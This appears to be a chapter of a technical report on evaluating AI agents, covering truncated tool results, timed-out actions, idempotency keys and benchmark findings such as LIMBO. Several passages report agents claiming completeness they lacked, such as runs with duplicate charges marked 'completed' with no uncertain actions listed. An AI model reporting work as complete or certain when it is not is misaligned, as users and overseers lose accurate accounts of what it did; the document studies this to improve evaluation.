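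Cutting the result between records keeps the text valid and lets the harness report exactly how many records are shown. In the example, a notice such as "Showing 98 of 400 invoices. Filter by status or ask for the next page." takes up the space of two invoices. If the result contains several lists, the harness can keep some rows of each, as Sehgal and colleagues do in their repaired version. Invoice 287 is still missing, however, so the agent has to act on the notice to find it.

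Saving the output to a file loses nothing. Bai and colleagues state their rule as a formula. Let *y* be the full output, |*y*| its length and *B* the limit. If |*y*| ≤ *B*, the model receives *y* itself. Otherwise it receives

head(*y*) + *n* + tail(*y*),

where *n* is a notice that gives the full size and the location of a file containing all of *y*. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, turns the idea into a requirement that a developer can test: every result the model sees should be non-empty and limited in size, while the full output stays retrievable. The word "non-empty" is there because a blank result looks like a failure. Joshi also warns that a saved file may contain secrets that nobody has removed, which for a billing service could mean card details.

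Many harnesses combine these rules. The harness Li and colleagues built for Toolathlon cuts results at 100,000 characters, but keeps the full text and gives the agent tools to search it or read it in pages of 10,000 characters.

There is no common standard for handling oversized tool results. Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven current packages for building agents. langchain-core contains a function that keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three packages don't cut tool results at all, so the outcome depends on what happens when the model's context fills up. The only truncation they found that follows the structure of its input is in a component for shell commands, which removes whole lines and adds a notice.

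Some harnesses blank out old tool results when a conversation nears the model's context limit, including results that arrived complete. Joshi suggests keeping one line about each result. An agent that read all 400 invoices at the start of a long task may no longer have them when it decides whom to charge.

### Results that fit but are hard to search

Raising the limit to 24,000 characters would include invoice 287 in the result, but the model would still have to find it. In *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with untruncated results. They generated long records of an agent solving puzzles where it had to identify a hidden item from its attributes, then asked models questions about the records. In one format, the tool returned only the items that matched all the requested attributes, so the record had many short results. In the other, it returned a full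 list for each attribute, so the record had fewer, longer results. The total length was about the same in both formats.

At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 36.0 percent of questions about tool results correctly in the short format and 25.3 percent in the long one. Fang and colleagues calculated how many tokens a model must go through to find and combine the evidence for each question. The average was about 3,000 in the short format and 11,400 in the long one. For questions about the puzzle's own feedback, the model had to go through fewer tokens in the long format (about 500, compared with 2,000 in the short one), and accuracy was higher, at 68.2 percent compared with 47.3 percent.

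The total length of what a model reads is a poor guide to difficulty. The evidence span predicts accuracy better, although this comparison rests on four averages from an older model. The long format also required the model to work out which items the lists had in common. This result suggests that a filter for unpaid invoices helps in the invoice task even when the full list would fit, because it shrinks the span to a single row. Shorter rows help too. Anthropic recommends letting the agent choose between detailed and concise results, and in its example, the concise version of a message thread takes 72 tokens instead of 206.

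An earlier study, *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions about JSON results from real services. As the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7 percent for GPT-4o and by 91 percent for Mistral-large. The models did better when the answer came late in the result, the part that is lost if only the beginning is kept. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

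One of Kate and colleagues' comparisons may have aged better. The models either read the result and answered, or wrote a program to extract the answer. When questions required filtering or combining records, every model was more accurate when it wrote a program. When the task was to look up a single value, ten of the 15 did better by reading. Finding the one unpaid invoice among 400 is a filtering task, so an agent that can run code should probably write a program for it.

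In Toolathlon, 15 to 35 percent of runs, depending on the model, included an overlong result, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Li and colleagues note that these tasks were often logically simple, such as comparing prices, and that models got stuck trying to work through the output. The tasks differ from the ones without overlong results, so the gap in success rates doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from length.

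### What agents do after an announced cut

A notice that a result has been cut is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) examined 600 published runs of programming agents, which used two open models in two harnesses. Of the 56,164 tool results, 518 carried a marker showing that the harness had cut them. The marker came with advice in 468 cases, such as using a search command to narrow the output, and with no advice in the other 50.

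The agent narrowed its query in the next action 76.9 percent of the time after a marker with advice, compared with 44.0 percent after a bare marker. No agent repeated the same command, and only one ended its run right after a marker with advice. This fits Anthropic's recommendation that a truncated result should steer the agent towards smaller, more targeted searches.

The harness decided which results came with advice, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the 44.0 percent figure represents only 22 of 50 actions. The published collection also leaves out runs that reached the maximum number of steps. Kumar and Pandey point out that this would exclude an agent that reread a huge log until it ran out of steps. The records also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing content. An experiment that assigned the wording at random would settle much of this and would be inexpensive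 to run.

Agents seem much less inclined to page through a long result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports on software that sits between several programming agents and services such as project trackers, and shortens results that are too long. In the software's production logs, no agent ever asked for a second chunk of a shortened result. This is consistent with Kumar and Pandey's findings, because a new, narrower search doesn't count as asking for the next chunk. A notice reading "page 1 of 4" may therefore not be enough to get an agent to read the rest, and an evaluator should check whether agents use paging before treating it as a remedy.

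Saved files also have drawbacks. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions and a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. The harness either pasted the report into the tool result, cut to a fixed length, or gave the agent a table of contents and let it choose which lines to read. The agents computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but they answered with that value less often when they had to look it up in the report. Sehgal and colleagues, who discuss this study, say the loss appeared in only some models.

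Files worked better in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, where agents searched large networks of linked records for items matching a description. Agents using GPT-6-Luna put a correct item first in 75.2 percent of 710 queries when they could read the complete files and write Python code. The figure was 68.3 percent with the same files but only shell commands, and 72.8 percent with ready-made search tools and no files. The advantage therefore came from being able to process the files with code, not from the files alone. These queries required filtering and combining data, whereas the chemistry questions mostly required reading off one value. Kate and colleagues found the same division between these two kinds of task.

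### What a cut costs the agent

The most detailed evidence on cutting results short comes from Sehgal and colleagues, whose agent looks for the causes of faults in computer systems by reading traces, which are detailed logs of what the operating system did. In 720 runs, its tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut 3,827 of them, about a third, keeping only the beginning, and every cut left invalid JSON. The longest prompt filled less than 6 percent of the model's context window, so there was room for much more text.

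Of two neighbouring lists in the same results, the list of processes that started during the trace reached the model in 99.3 percent of 742 calls, and the list of processes already running reached it in 4.7 percent. The agent was also more accurate when a newly started process caused the fault. It identified between 40 and 55 of 60 such faults, depending on the test, but between 0 and 24 of 60 when the process had been running all along.

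To test whether the cut caused the errors, Sehgal and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they put the faulty rule back and held everything else fixed. They didn't rely on a before-and-after comparison, partly because they had added two new analysis tools when they repaired the harness, so it would have mixed the effects of both changes. The table gives medians per run for faults caused by a newly started process.

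| How the harness delivered results | Correct runs | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 |
| Beginning only | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 |
| Beginning only, with the order of fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 |
| Reversed order, nothing cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 |

The researchers had predicted in writing that reversing the order would lower accuracy, because it moved the list naming the process at fault past the point where the result was cut off. The list was cut off, but the agent still identified that process every time. It was the busiest process in the trace, so it appeared near the top of other tables the agent built. Without the list, the agent made 43 percent more tool calls and ran twice as many computations.

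A score based only on correct answers would have missed the defect. The result also suggests that a cut will lead to wrong answers when the agent has no other way to get the missing fact. Sehgal and colleagues tried such a case with the production trace described earlier. The agent named the right service in three of six runs with whole records and in none of five with the faulty rule. If the rule made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the runs with whole records about one time in eight, so the effect on accuracy remains unproven. The study also covers only one harness, one model and one kind of task.

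### Building the test

An evaluation of long results should keep the question and the correct answer fixed while the result gets longer. In the invoice task, the evaluator can start with 50 invoices, which fit easily, and add paid ones until there are 100, 400 or 2,000. The request and the one correct charge stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the length of the result or from what the harness did to it.

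The position of the unpaid invoice should vary separately from the length:

- *Before the cut*, at row 50, the agent can see the invoice however long the list becomes. Failures here come from difficulty in searching, or from the agent reacting badly to the notice.
- *At the cut*, the limit splits the record. If the tool adds a 30-character heading to the list, row 100 straddles the limit, and the model might see the invoice's number and amount but not its status. A careless agent may fill in the rest.
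- *After the cut*, at row 287, the agent can find the invoice only by taking another step.

For each position, the evaluator can give the agent no notice, a bare "output truncated", a count such as "100 of 400", or a count with advice on how to filter. A misleading notice such as "Found 100 invoices" is also worth including, because real tools produce such messages. Comparing a count with and without advice would test Kumar and Pandey's observation experimentally.

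Some test cases should include a plausible wrong answer in the part of the result the agent sees. Suppose the user asks the agent to charge the customer for the most overdue invoice. The invoice in row 60 is ten days overdue and the one in row 287 is ninety days overdue, but the agent sees only the first 100 rows. It has no obvious reason to look further, so it may charge the customer for the wrong invoice. This case is harder than one where the only unpaid invoice comes after row 100, because finding no unpaid invoice conflicts with the user's request and may prompt the agent to search again.

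The test also needs cases where the customer has no unpaid invoice. Without them, an agent that always assumed something was missing would score well. A few cases should offer no filter, no further pages and no saved file, so the correct response is to tell the user the list is incomplete.

Before running any of these tests, the evaluator should check whether the agent could find the answer without the missing row. A payment reminder in the mail folder or a line reading "balance due: 40" could lead the agent to it, much as the busy process did in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment. Such clues are realistic and may be worth testing deliberately, but an evaluator who overlooks one will underestimate how much damage a cut can do.

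### Scoring claims of completeness

An agent makes a *false claim of completeness* if its final message states or implies that it covered the whole list when the results it received did not. This is a separate error from a wrong answer, and either can occur without the other:

| What happened | Final message | Answer | Claim of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received 100 of 400 invoices and stopped | "The customer has no unpaid invoices" | Wrong | False |
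| The agent received 100 of 400 and had no way to get more | "None of the first 100 is unpaid. I could not see the other 300" | Incomplete | None |
| The agent received 100 of 400, and no invoice is in fact unpaid | "The customer has no unpaid invoices" | Right by luck | False |
| The agent received all 400 and overlooked number 287 | "I checked all 400 invoices and none is unpaid" | Wrong | True |

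An agent that filters by status doesn't need to receive all 400 rows, because the billing service has searched them. The agent can justifiably claim to have covered the list as long as the filter has no hidden limit.

Two failures in Toolathlon show why it matters to users whether an agent makes clear that its work is unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4 had to add 116 tasks to a shared page and added 91. Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse ten years of music charts, finished only 1940, and closed by explaining that the same steps would work for the other years. The benchmark marks both runs as failures, but someone who reads Grok's closing message knows what is left to do, whereas a page with 91 entries doesn't show that 25 are missing.

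Graders have to check what the agent concluded, not just what it mentioned. Sehgal and colleagues' first scoring program gave credit whenever the right process appeared anywhere in the answer. For one configuration, it counted 14 of 15 runs as correct, although the agent had settled on the right process in only two. On the invoice task, the ledger makes this easier because it records which invoice the agent charged, but the grader still has to read the final message to score the claim of completeness.

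*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* separates two causes of wrong answers by recording whether the correct value appeared in any tool result the agent received and whether the agent answered with it. An agent that wrongly reports no unpaid invoices may never have received invoice 287, or it may have received the invoice and failed to use it, which better notices won't fix.

### Telling the model's failures from the harness's

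The transcript can't always show who is at fault. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a log of what the tool delivered doesn't show what the harness removed before writing the log. The evaluator should therefore store both the full output of every tool call and the exact text sent to the model.

With the full and shortened versions saved, the evaluator can test the harness without running a model. A short program applies the cutting rule to each full output and checks that the needed record remains, the text is still valid, and any notice of the cut is present and accurate. The same input always gives the same result, so one pass is enough. Sehgal and colleagues did this with 864 recorded results. Keeping only the beginning of each result broke every one that was over the limit, while their whole-record rule broke none. Half of the process listings were over the limit, but only 1 percent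 of the small summaries were, so a spot check of a few typical calls could easily have missed the problem.

The replay also shows how to assign responsibility for a failed run:

1. If the delivered text contains invoice 287, the failure lies with the model, though a tool that returns 400 rows when asked for one has made the task harder than it needs to be.
2. If the invoice is missing but the notice is accurate and a filter, page or file would have produced it, the model had what it needed and the failure is again mainly its own. Should most agents ignore the same notice, the wording is probably at fault too.
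3. If the notice is accurate but there is no way to get the rest, the harness is responsible for the missing answer. The model is responsible only for what it claims.
4. If there is no notice, or a false one, the failure belongs to the harness or the tool. An agent that filtered its query from the start deserves credit, but one that trusted a tidy list does not deserve the blame.

Even a clear result from the replay shows only that the evidence never reached the agent. To find out whether the evidence would have changed the agent's action, the evaluator has to run the same model on the same task and give it the full record. If the agent still fails to charge for invoice 287, it has a problem that repairing the harness will not fix.

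## Actions whose outcome is unknown

An agent with the right invoice number sends a valid request to charge 40 dollars, and ten seconds later the harness returns a timeout. Li, whose LIMBO environment simulates such failures, distinguishes five *outcome states*, meaning what may have happened to a request without the agent seeing it. The table's last two columns show how many charges result if the agent repeats the call or does nothing more.

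| Outcome state | What happened | The agent receives | If it repeats the call | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The service never executed the request | Timeout | 1 | 0 |
| Committed | The service executed it, but the network lost the reply | Timeout | 2 | 1 |
| Late | The service executes it after the harness has stopped waiting | Timeout | 2 | 1 |
| Partial | In a batch for several customers, only the first charges went through | Timeout | 2 for some customers, 1 for others | 1 for some, 0 for others |
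| Duplicated | The network delivered the request twice, and the service executed both copies | Success | (no reason to repeat) | 2 |

Repeating the call is right only in the first row, and stopping only in the second and third. The third row is a *late commit*, an action that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it. A related mismatch can occur in gRPC, a framework for calls between programs. According to its documentation, the client and server independently determine whether a call succeeded, so a call can finish on the server but fail at the client because the reply missed the deadline.

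### Which responses are ambiguous

A timeout is the standard case of an ambiguous outcome, but some other responses are harder to classify.

*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns a 500 server error as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects before the error occurred. An error message that the invoice number is missing is unambiguous, because the service rejected the request before executing anything.

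A reply such as "request accepted" may be ambiguous too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* includes in a tool's contract whether a response means the attempt has finished or only that the service has received the request. If the service has only received the request, a charge, for example, may still fail.

A success message after a double delivery means that at least one charge went through, but the agent doesn't know how many. Double delivery is especially awkward because nothing in the response gives the agent a reason to check.

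### Observation equivalence

Li uses the term *observation equivalence* for hidden states that look alike. Two outcome states *s* and *s*′ are observation-equivalent for a response *o* if *o* is equally likely in both, so P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s*′), and every read the agent makes before the action's effect becomes visible returns the same result in both.

The second condition makes the equivalence temporary, and how long it lasts depends on the tool. If the list of charges is always up to date, a single read distinguishes a committed charge from an absent one. But a charge that will go through at second 90 looks absent until then, and if the list also lags by two minutes, it looks absent until second 210.

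### Why checking first cannot guarantee one charge

A careful agent would list the charges after a timeout and repeat the call only if the charge is missing. Li proves that no strategy of this kind can guarantee exactly one execution when late commits are possible and nobody knows how late they can be. The proof has five premises:

1. The service executes every charge request that reaches it and does not recognise repeats.
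2. The agent's decisions depend only on what it observes, namely the responses to its calls and the results of its reads.
3. Until a delayed charge becomes visible, every read returns the same result as if the request had been lost.
4. If the first request was lost, only a second request can complete the task, and the agent is certain to complete it within some time *T* after the timeout.
5. A delayed request can take any length of time.

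The timeline below follows one agent through two situations, one where the network loses the request and one where the request waits in a queue for 90 seconds.

| Second | What the agent does | Charges if the request was lost | Charges if it was delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the charge | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Receives a timeout | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Lists the charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | Sends the charge again and receives a success message | 1 | 1 |
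| 90 | Has already reported that it is done | 1 | 2 |

Up to second 15, the agent observes the same things whether the first request was lost or only delayed, so it acts the same way in both cases. The second request is necessary if the first was lost but causes a double charge if the first was delayed.

Waiting longer before repeating the call doesn't solve this. If the agent waits ten minutes before it reads and repeats the call, a request that takes effect after eleven minutes still causes a double charge. In general, let λ be the time that an effect takes to show up in reads. If the agent always completes the task within *T* when the request was lost, it will charge the customer twice whenever the request takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout. Choosing at random doesn't help either. An agent that repeats the call half the time charges twice in half of the delayed cases and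 leaves the invoice unpaid in half of the lost ones.

The proof shows that every checking strategy fails for some delay, but the strategy still works for shorter delays, so a late commit doesn't always lead to a double charge. An agent can also avoid all duplicates by never repeating a timed-out call, but then premise 4 no longer holds, and the company sometimes doesn't get its 40 dollars.

### Ways out of the argument

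A known time limit removes premise 5. If the billing service guarantees that it executes a request within Δ seconds of the timeout or not at all, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds, read once and act on the result. Li notes that few services document such a limit, and none of LIMBO's tools do. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* adds that a limit on the first request doesn't automatically apply to later ones. If the agent repeats the charge and the second request also times out, the agent must wait again.

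An agent can easily mishandle a read delay even when the tool's description states it. Suppose the agent emails a receipt at second 0 and gets a timeout at second 10, and the sent folder lags by two minutes. The agent waits two minutes after the timeout, searches the folder at second 130 and finds nothing, because the folder then shows only messages sent by second 10. If the original email went out at second 90, it will not appear until second 210, so the agent will send the receipt twice despite having followed the documentation.

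A better query could make premise 3 false. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* distinguishes a query's accuracy from its finality. A query can correctly report that there are no charges while an earlier request is still on its way. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) includes a lookup that reads the status of the original request and can report it as pending. An agent with such a tool could wait until the request had finished or failed. Most billing tools offer only a list of charges, which cannot show whether a request is still pending.

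The agent can also ask a human, which helps if the human can see pending requests, cancel them or call the payment provider. Someone who only checks the same list of charges learns no more than the agent, although a delayed charge may appear while the agent waits for an answer. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* points out that the answer may also come too late if the task has a deadline.

Refunding the second charge is no way out either, because the effect ledger still contains both.

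### How an idempotency key solves the problem

Premise 1 is the one the service's developers can change. An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service executes the request at most once, even if the caller repeats it. For the charge, the agent might send the key `invoice-1042-charge` with its first request and any repeat.

In the timeline above, the agent still repeats the call at second 15, and the service charges the card and records the key. When the delayed original arrives at second 90, the service finds the key in its records and doesn't charge the card again. If the original had gone through first, the service would have ignored the repeat and returned the original result, so the agent doesn't need to find out which request arrived first.

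Li's second proof covers all five outcome states. It assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent repeats the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. The service executes the request at most once because every copy carries the same key, and at least once because the agent keeps retrying.

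Real services meet these assumptions only in part. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its interface saves the first response for each key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a 500 error. After such an error, an agent that keeps repeating the request with the same key will get the same error each time and still won't know whether the charge went through. Stripe advises developers to look up the charge and check the notifications it sends to their servers. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response, which is much closer to what the proof requires.

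A repeated request may also arrive while the service is still processing the original. A draft internet standard for idempotency keys, by Jena, recommends that the service return a conflict error. Stripe tells developers to wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second charge. An agent that responds to the conflict error by choosing a new key would lose the protection against duplicate actions.

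Keys also expire, so a key protects the customer only if it outlasts any delayed request. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 and honours them for 30 days in version 2. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes for its subscription-billing service. If a repeat succeeds at second 15 and the original arrives after the service has discarded the key, the service may charge the card again. One of LIMBO's faults draws delays from a distribution between 40 seconds and two hours, with about a quarter longer than 30 minutes. Real requests may rarely be delayed that long.

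Software can also prevent a second charge without establishing whether the first went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran the actions proposed in 96 stored model responses through software that crashed at chosen moments. In 200 cases where the same action came up again after a crash, the full version of the software repeated no effects, while each simpler version repeated 117. When Xu switched off the step that consults the target system after a crash, the software still repeated no effects, but it couldn't establish what had happened in any of the 100 cases where the crash came after the effect. On the invoice task, the customer would have paid once, but the agent wouldn't know whether to send the receipt.

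### How LIMBO tests agents

Li's proofs describe what is possible, and LIMBO measures what agents do. It simulates six services whose rules follow those of real products:

| Service | Typical action | Accepts a key? | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Charge a card | Yes | List of charges, always current |
| Mail | Send an email | No | Sent folder, up to 2 minutes behind |
| Social media | Publish a post | On one of four platforms | Varies: one list runs 3 minutes behind, and one platform has no list |
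| Tickets | Open a ticket | No | Current list, or a search that runs 2 minutes behind |
| Database | Insert a row | No | Current query |
| Deployment | Release software | No | Current list of runs |

Some other actions are safe to repeat without a key. Refunding a charge twice, for example, returns the money only once.

Twelve task templates combine these services, with varying product names, customers and amounts. The agent can also wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or escalate to a human operator. The operator takes 15 simulated minutes to answer and knows what happened to each write that returned an error. At the end, the agent submits a report with a status and a list of any actions whose outcome it considers uncertain.

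LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault at the boundary of the service:

| Response to the agent | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout (4 faults) | The service never executed the request, executed it at once, executes it 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or executes it after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
| Error 500 (2 faults) | The service did or did not execute the request |
| Timeout on a batch (1 fault) | The service executed the first half |
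| Success (1 fault) | The service executed the request twice |
| Clear refusal (4 faults) | The service did not execute the request because it was briefly unavailable, down for good, limiting requests or expecting a renamed field |

Each fault is tied to a particular call, such as the first charge for a given customer, so every model is tested with the same fault in the same simulated world. If the agent's first attempt is malformed, the service returns its real error and the fault applies to the next matching call instead. When the run ends, any requests still in progress go through, and a program grades the run from the effect ledger without a language model as a judge.

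Li tested nine models in a minimal harness and some of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Li also tried different tool contracts and recovery aids, for a total of 25,930 graded runs.

A study like this is valid only if agents can't tell from the response whether the timed-out action went through. Li checked this by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in whether it had. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87 percent of these pairs, compared with 82 percent for two independent runs of the same world, so the action's outcome had no visible effect on what agents did first.

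### When agents duplicate an action

When the service had executed an action but its reply was lost, the six frontier models in the study (the most capable ones) duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked before repeating it. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent. When the service returned a misleading 500 error, the frontier models duplicated the action in 8 percent of runs and the weaker two in 47 percent.

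The frontier models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs with late commits and 74 percent of runs with double deliveries. The table shows each model's duplicate rates in percent, and the last column shows exactly-once success across all faults.

| Model | Lost reply, 500 error or partial batch | Late commit | Double delivery | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 | 79 |
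| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 51 |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87 percent of its planned runs, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures.

Eight of the nine models have nearly the same rate of double deliveries, although they differ widely in the first column. The 74 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's actions lack protection against repeats. A different mix of services would change it, so it shouldn't be quoted as a general failure rate of AI agents.

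An agent that checks whether a timed-out action succeeded can still duplicate it if the action takes effect after the check. In two runs of the same task, the agent had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and the request timed out. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, published it again and reported that the task was complete. The original post then appeared at second 90, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra also listed the posts, but escalated to the operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once.

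Waiting before repeating a request often did not help. In 123 late-commit runs, the agent waited at least a minute before resending the request, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Nearly all involved a service whose reads lag. The agents waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error, the same mistake as in the receipt example above. Agents that never repeated the request ended with a duplicate in only 1 of 84 runs.

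When a request returned a timeout or a 500 error and the service hadn't executed it, the agents completed the task in 99 percent of runs and duplicated the action in only 0.6 percent, so they weren't simply reckless. But they showed no sign of taking extra care with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous response, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6 percent of runs and reversible ones in 6.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

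### Why actions that agents cannot check did better

For the invoice, it matters more which action fails than which model the company uses. Li compares the frontier models' duplicate rates by type of action, over all the faults where the service executed at least part of the request and the agent received an error or a timeout:

| Type of action | Duplicate rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Safe to repeat by nature | 0.0 |
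| Accepts a key, like the charge | 1.5 |
| No key, reads always current | 28 |
| No key, reads lag, like the receipt | 31 |
| No key and no way to check | 13 |

The charge is fairly safe because these models attached a key in 98 percent of such runs without being told to. The receipt is far more likely to be sent twice.

Surprisingly, agents duplicated actions less often when they had no means of checking (last row). Li attributes this to their asking for help. Without a list to consult, frontier models escalated to the operator in 87 percent of runs, and the operator told them what had happened. When they had a list, they usually read it (in 96 percent of runs if it was current and 89 percent if it lagged) and trusted it, even when it could not yet show the action's effect.

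Li concludes that a read path that cannot show delayed effects is worse than no read path. The data support this for late commits, but a company shouldn't respond by removing its list of charges. When agents checked the list before retrying after a lost reply, they duplicated the action in 0.8 percent of runs if the list was current and 13.4 percent if it lagged. The low duplicate rate for uncheckable actions also depends on an operator who always answers and is always right, and it comes from a single social media platform. In a separate test where the operator never answered, the duplicate rate barely changed (26 percent, compared with 28 percent). But agents could check nearly all the actions in that test, so it provides little evidence about uncheckable ones.

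### Adding keys to every action

To find out how much the tool contract matters, Li added idempotency keys to every action that was unsafe to repeat and changed nothing else. Across the four models tested, including the weaker MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent.

| Fault | Duplicates under the original contract (percent) | With keys on every action (percent) |
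|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading 500 error | 21 | 6 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 |
| Partial batch | 25 | 0 |
| Double delivery | 74 | 7 |

The agents attached a key in 98 percent of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they repeated it. Adding a key to the repeat can't prevent a duplicate if the original request had none. Agents repeated late requests with their original keys 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate.

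Li also estimated each factor's share of the explained variation in duplicates. When an immediate read could show what had happened, the model accounted for 53 percent and the contract for 30 percent. For late commits and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81 percent and the model for 8 percent. Li chose this split after planning the study. His preregistered pooled analysis attributed 36 percent to the contract, 9 percent to the model and most of the rest to the kind of fault.

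A harness can't make up for a weak contract. Li built a reference harness with information that no real harness would have, including which requests were still in transit. Under the original contract, it reached exactly-once success in only 87 percent of runs, because a harness can't stop the network from delivering a request twice.

### Do agents keep the same key?

Li's conclusion that "offering keys is enough" depends on agents reusing the keys. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, found a case where an agent did not reuse them. They studied agents that write Python code to operate simulated apps in the AppWorld environment. When a block of code fails halfway, some of its actions have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again.

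In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov replayed 17 such failures and let one model, GPT-OSS-20B, continue. Without identifiers, the model did something harmful in six of the 17 runs. It did so in five runs when it had to supply an identifier for each operation and the software did not execute repeats, and in seven when the software also blocked any action without an identifier. These differences are too small to be meaningful. The protection worked when the model reused an identifier, but the model usually invented a new one for the same operation. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon, a study of crash recovery in which agents generated new identifiers in 29 of 66 recoveries.

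These results conflict with LIMBO less than they appear to. LIMBO's agents repeated a single call, and the earlier call with its key was still in the conversation. The AppWorld agent had to recognise the same operation inside a rewritten program, and GPT-OSS-20B is much weaker than the frontier models in LIMBO. Still, it would be unwise to leave the choice of key to the model alone.

The harness could choose the key instead, for example by deriving it from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have worked in 30 harmful recoveries from recorded runs. Such a key would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them. In 30 runs, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as adding a product to a cart again after the agent had emptied it. In the other recoveries, the agent often deleted something or ordered the wrong product for the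 first time, which no key can catch.

On the invoice task, a key made from the customer's number and the amount would block a second, legitimate 40-dollar invoice on the same day, while a key made from the invoice number would let it through. Stripe similarly suggests a shopping cart's identifier as one possible source for the key. An exception is when the bank declines the card and the customer provides another one. The agent then needs a new key, but only after it has established that the first charge failed and is no longer in progress.

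### What waiting costs

The other remedy is to wait long enough before checking. Li tested harnesses that held back a repeated request until a set time, plus any known read lag, had passed since the original, and then checked whether the original had gone through. The table gives exactly-once success under late commits and the average run length in simulated minutes.

| Policy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay between 40 seconds and 2 hours |
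|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every action | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

When the delay is short and the harness waits slightly longer than that, waiting works better than keys as agents use them, and it adds less than a minute per run. A company whose billing provider guarantees such a limit can therefore solve the problem with a short wait. When delays vary widely, even waiting an hour works less well than keys, which add no waiting time. Li chose this distribution of delays himself, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a real service. An evaluator would need the service's own logs to estimate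 how long its requests can take.

### The effect of the harness

Under the same faults, the three production harnesses had about the same duplicate rate as the minimal one: 29 percent in Copilot CLI, 30 in Hermes and 26 in Codex CLI, compared with 27 in the minimal harness. When Li added keys to every action and ran GPT-5.6 Sol in all four harnesses, the rate was zero in each. Token use differed greatly, with Codex CLI using about 153,000 tokens per run and the minimal harness 12,000.

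A harness can still do harm. Li also tested one that repeated failed requests up to three times before showing the model anything, as many software libraries do by default. Exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent, because every lost reply led to a second execution that the agent had no chance to prevent. Wrappers that checked before each repeat avoided this, but brought little improvement for the stronger models, which already checked. Evaluators should therefore find out whether the harness repeats requests automatically before attributing duplicates to the model.

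### False reports of completion

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. The agent marked 90 percent of them "completed". In 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain, so someone who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

These figures combine mistakes that an agent could have reported with others that it couldn't have known about. Going by Li's published rates, about six in seven duplicates came from late commits or double deliveries. After a double delivery, the agent has seen only one ordinary success message. After a late commit, the duplicate may not exist until the agent has written its report, as in the LinkedIn example. In either case, the agent can honestly report "completed" based on everything it has observed.

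But after a late commit, the agent has seen the timeout, so it could report that the first request never received an answer and might still go through. LIMBO's report form has a field for this. An evaluator should therefore score the two faults separately and give the agent credit for identifying the unresolved request in its report, even if the customer is charged twice.

### How far the results carry over

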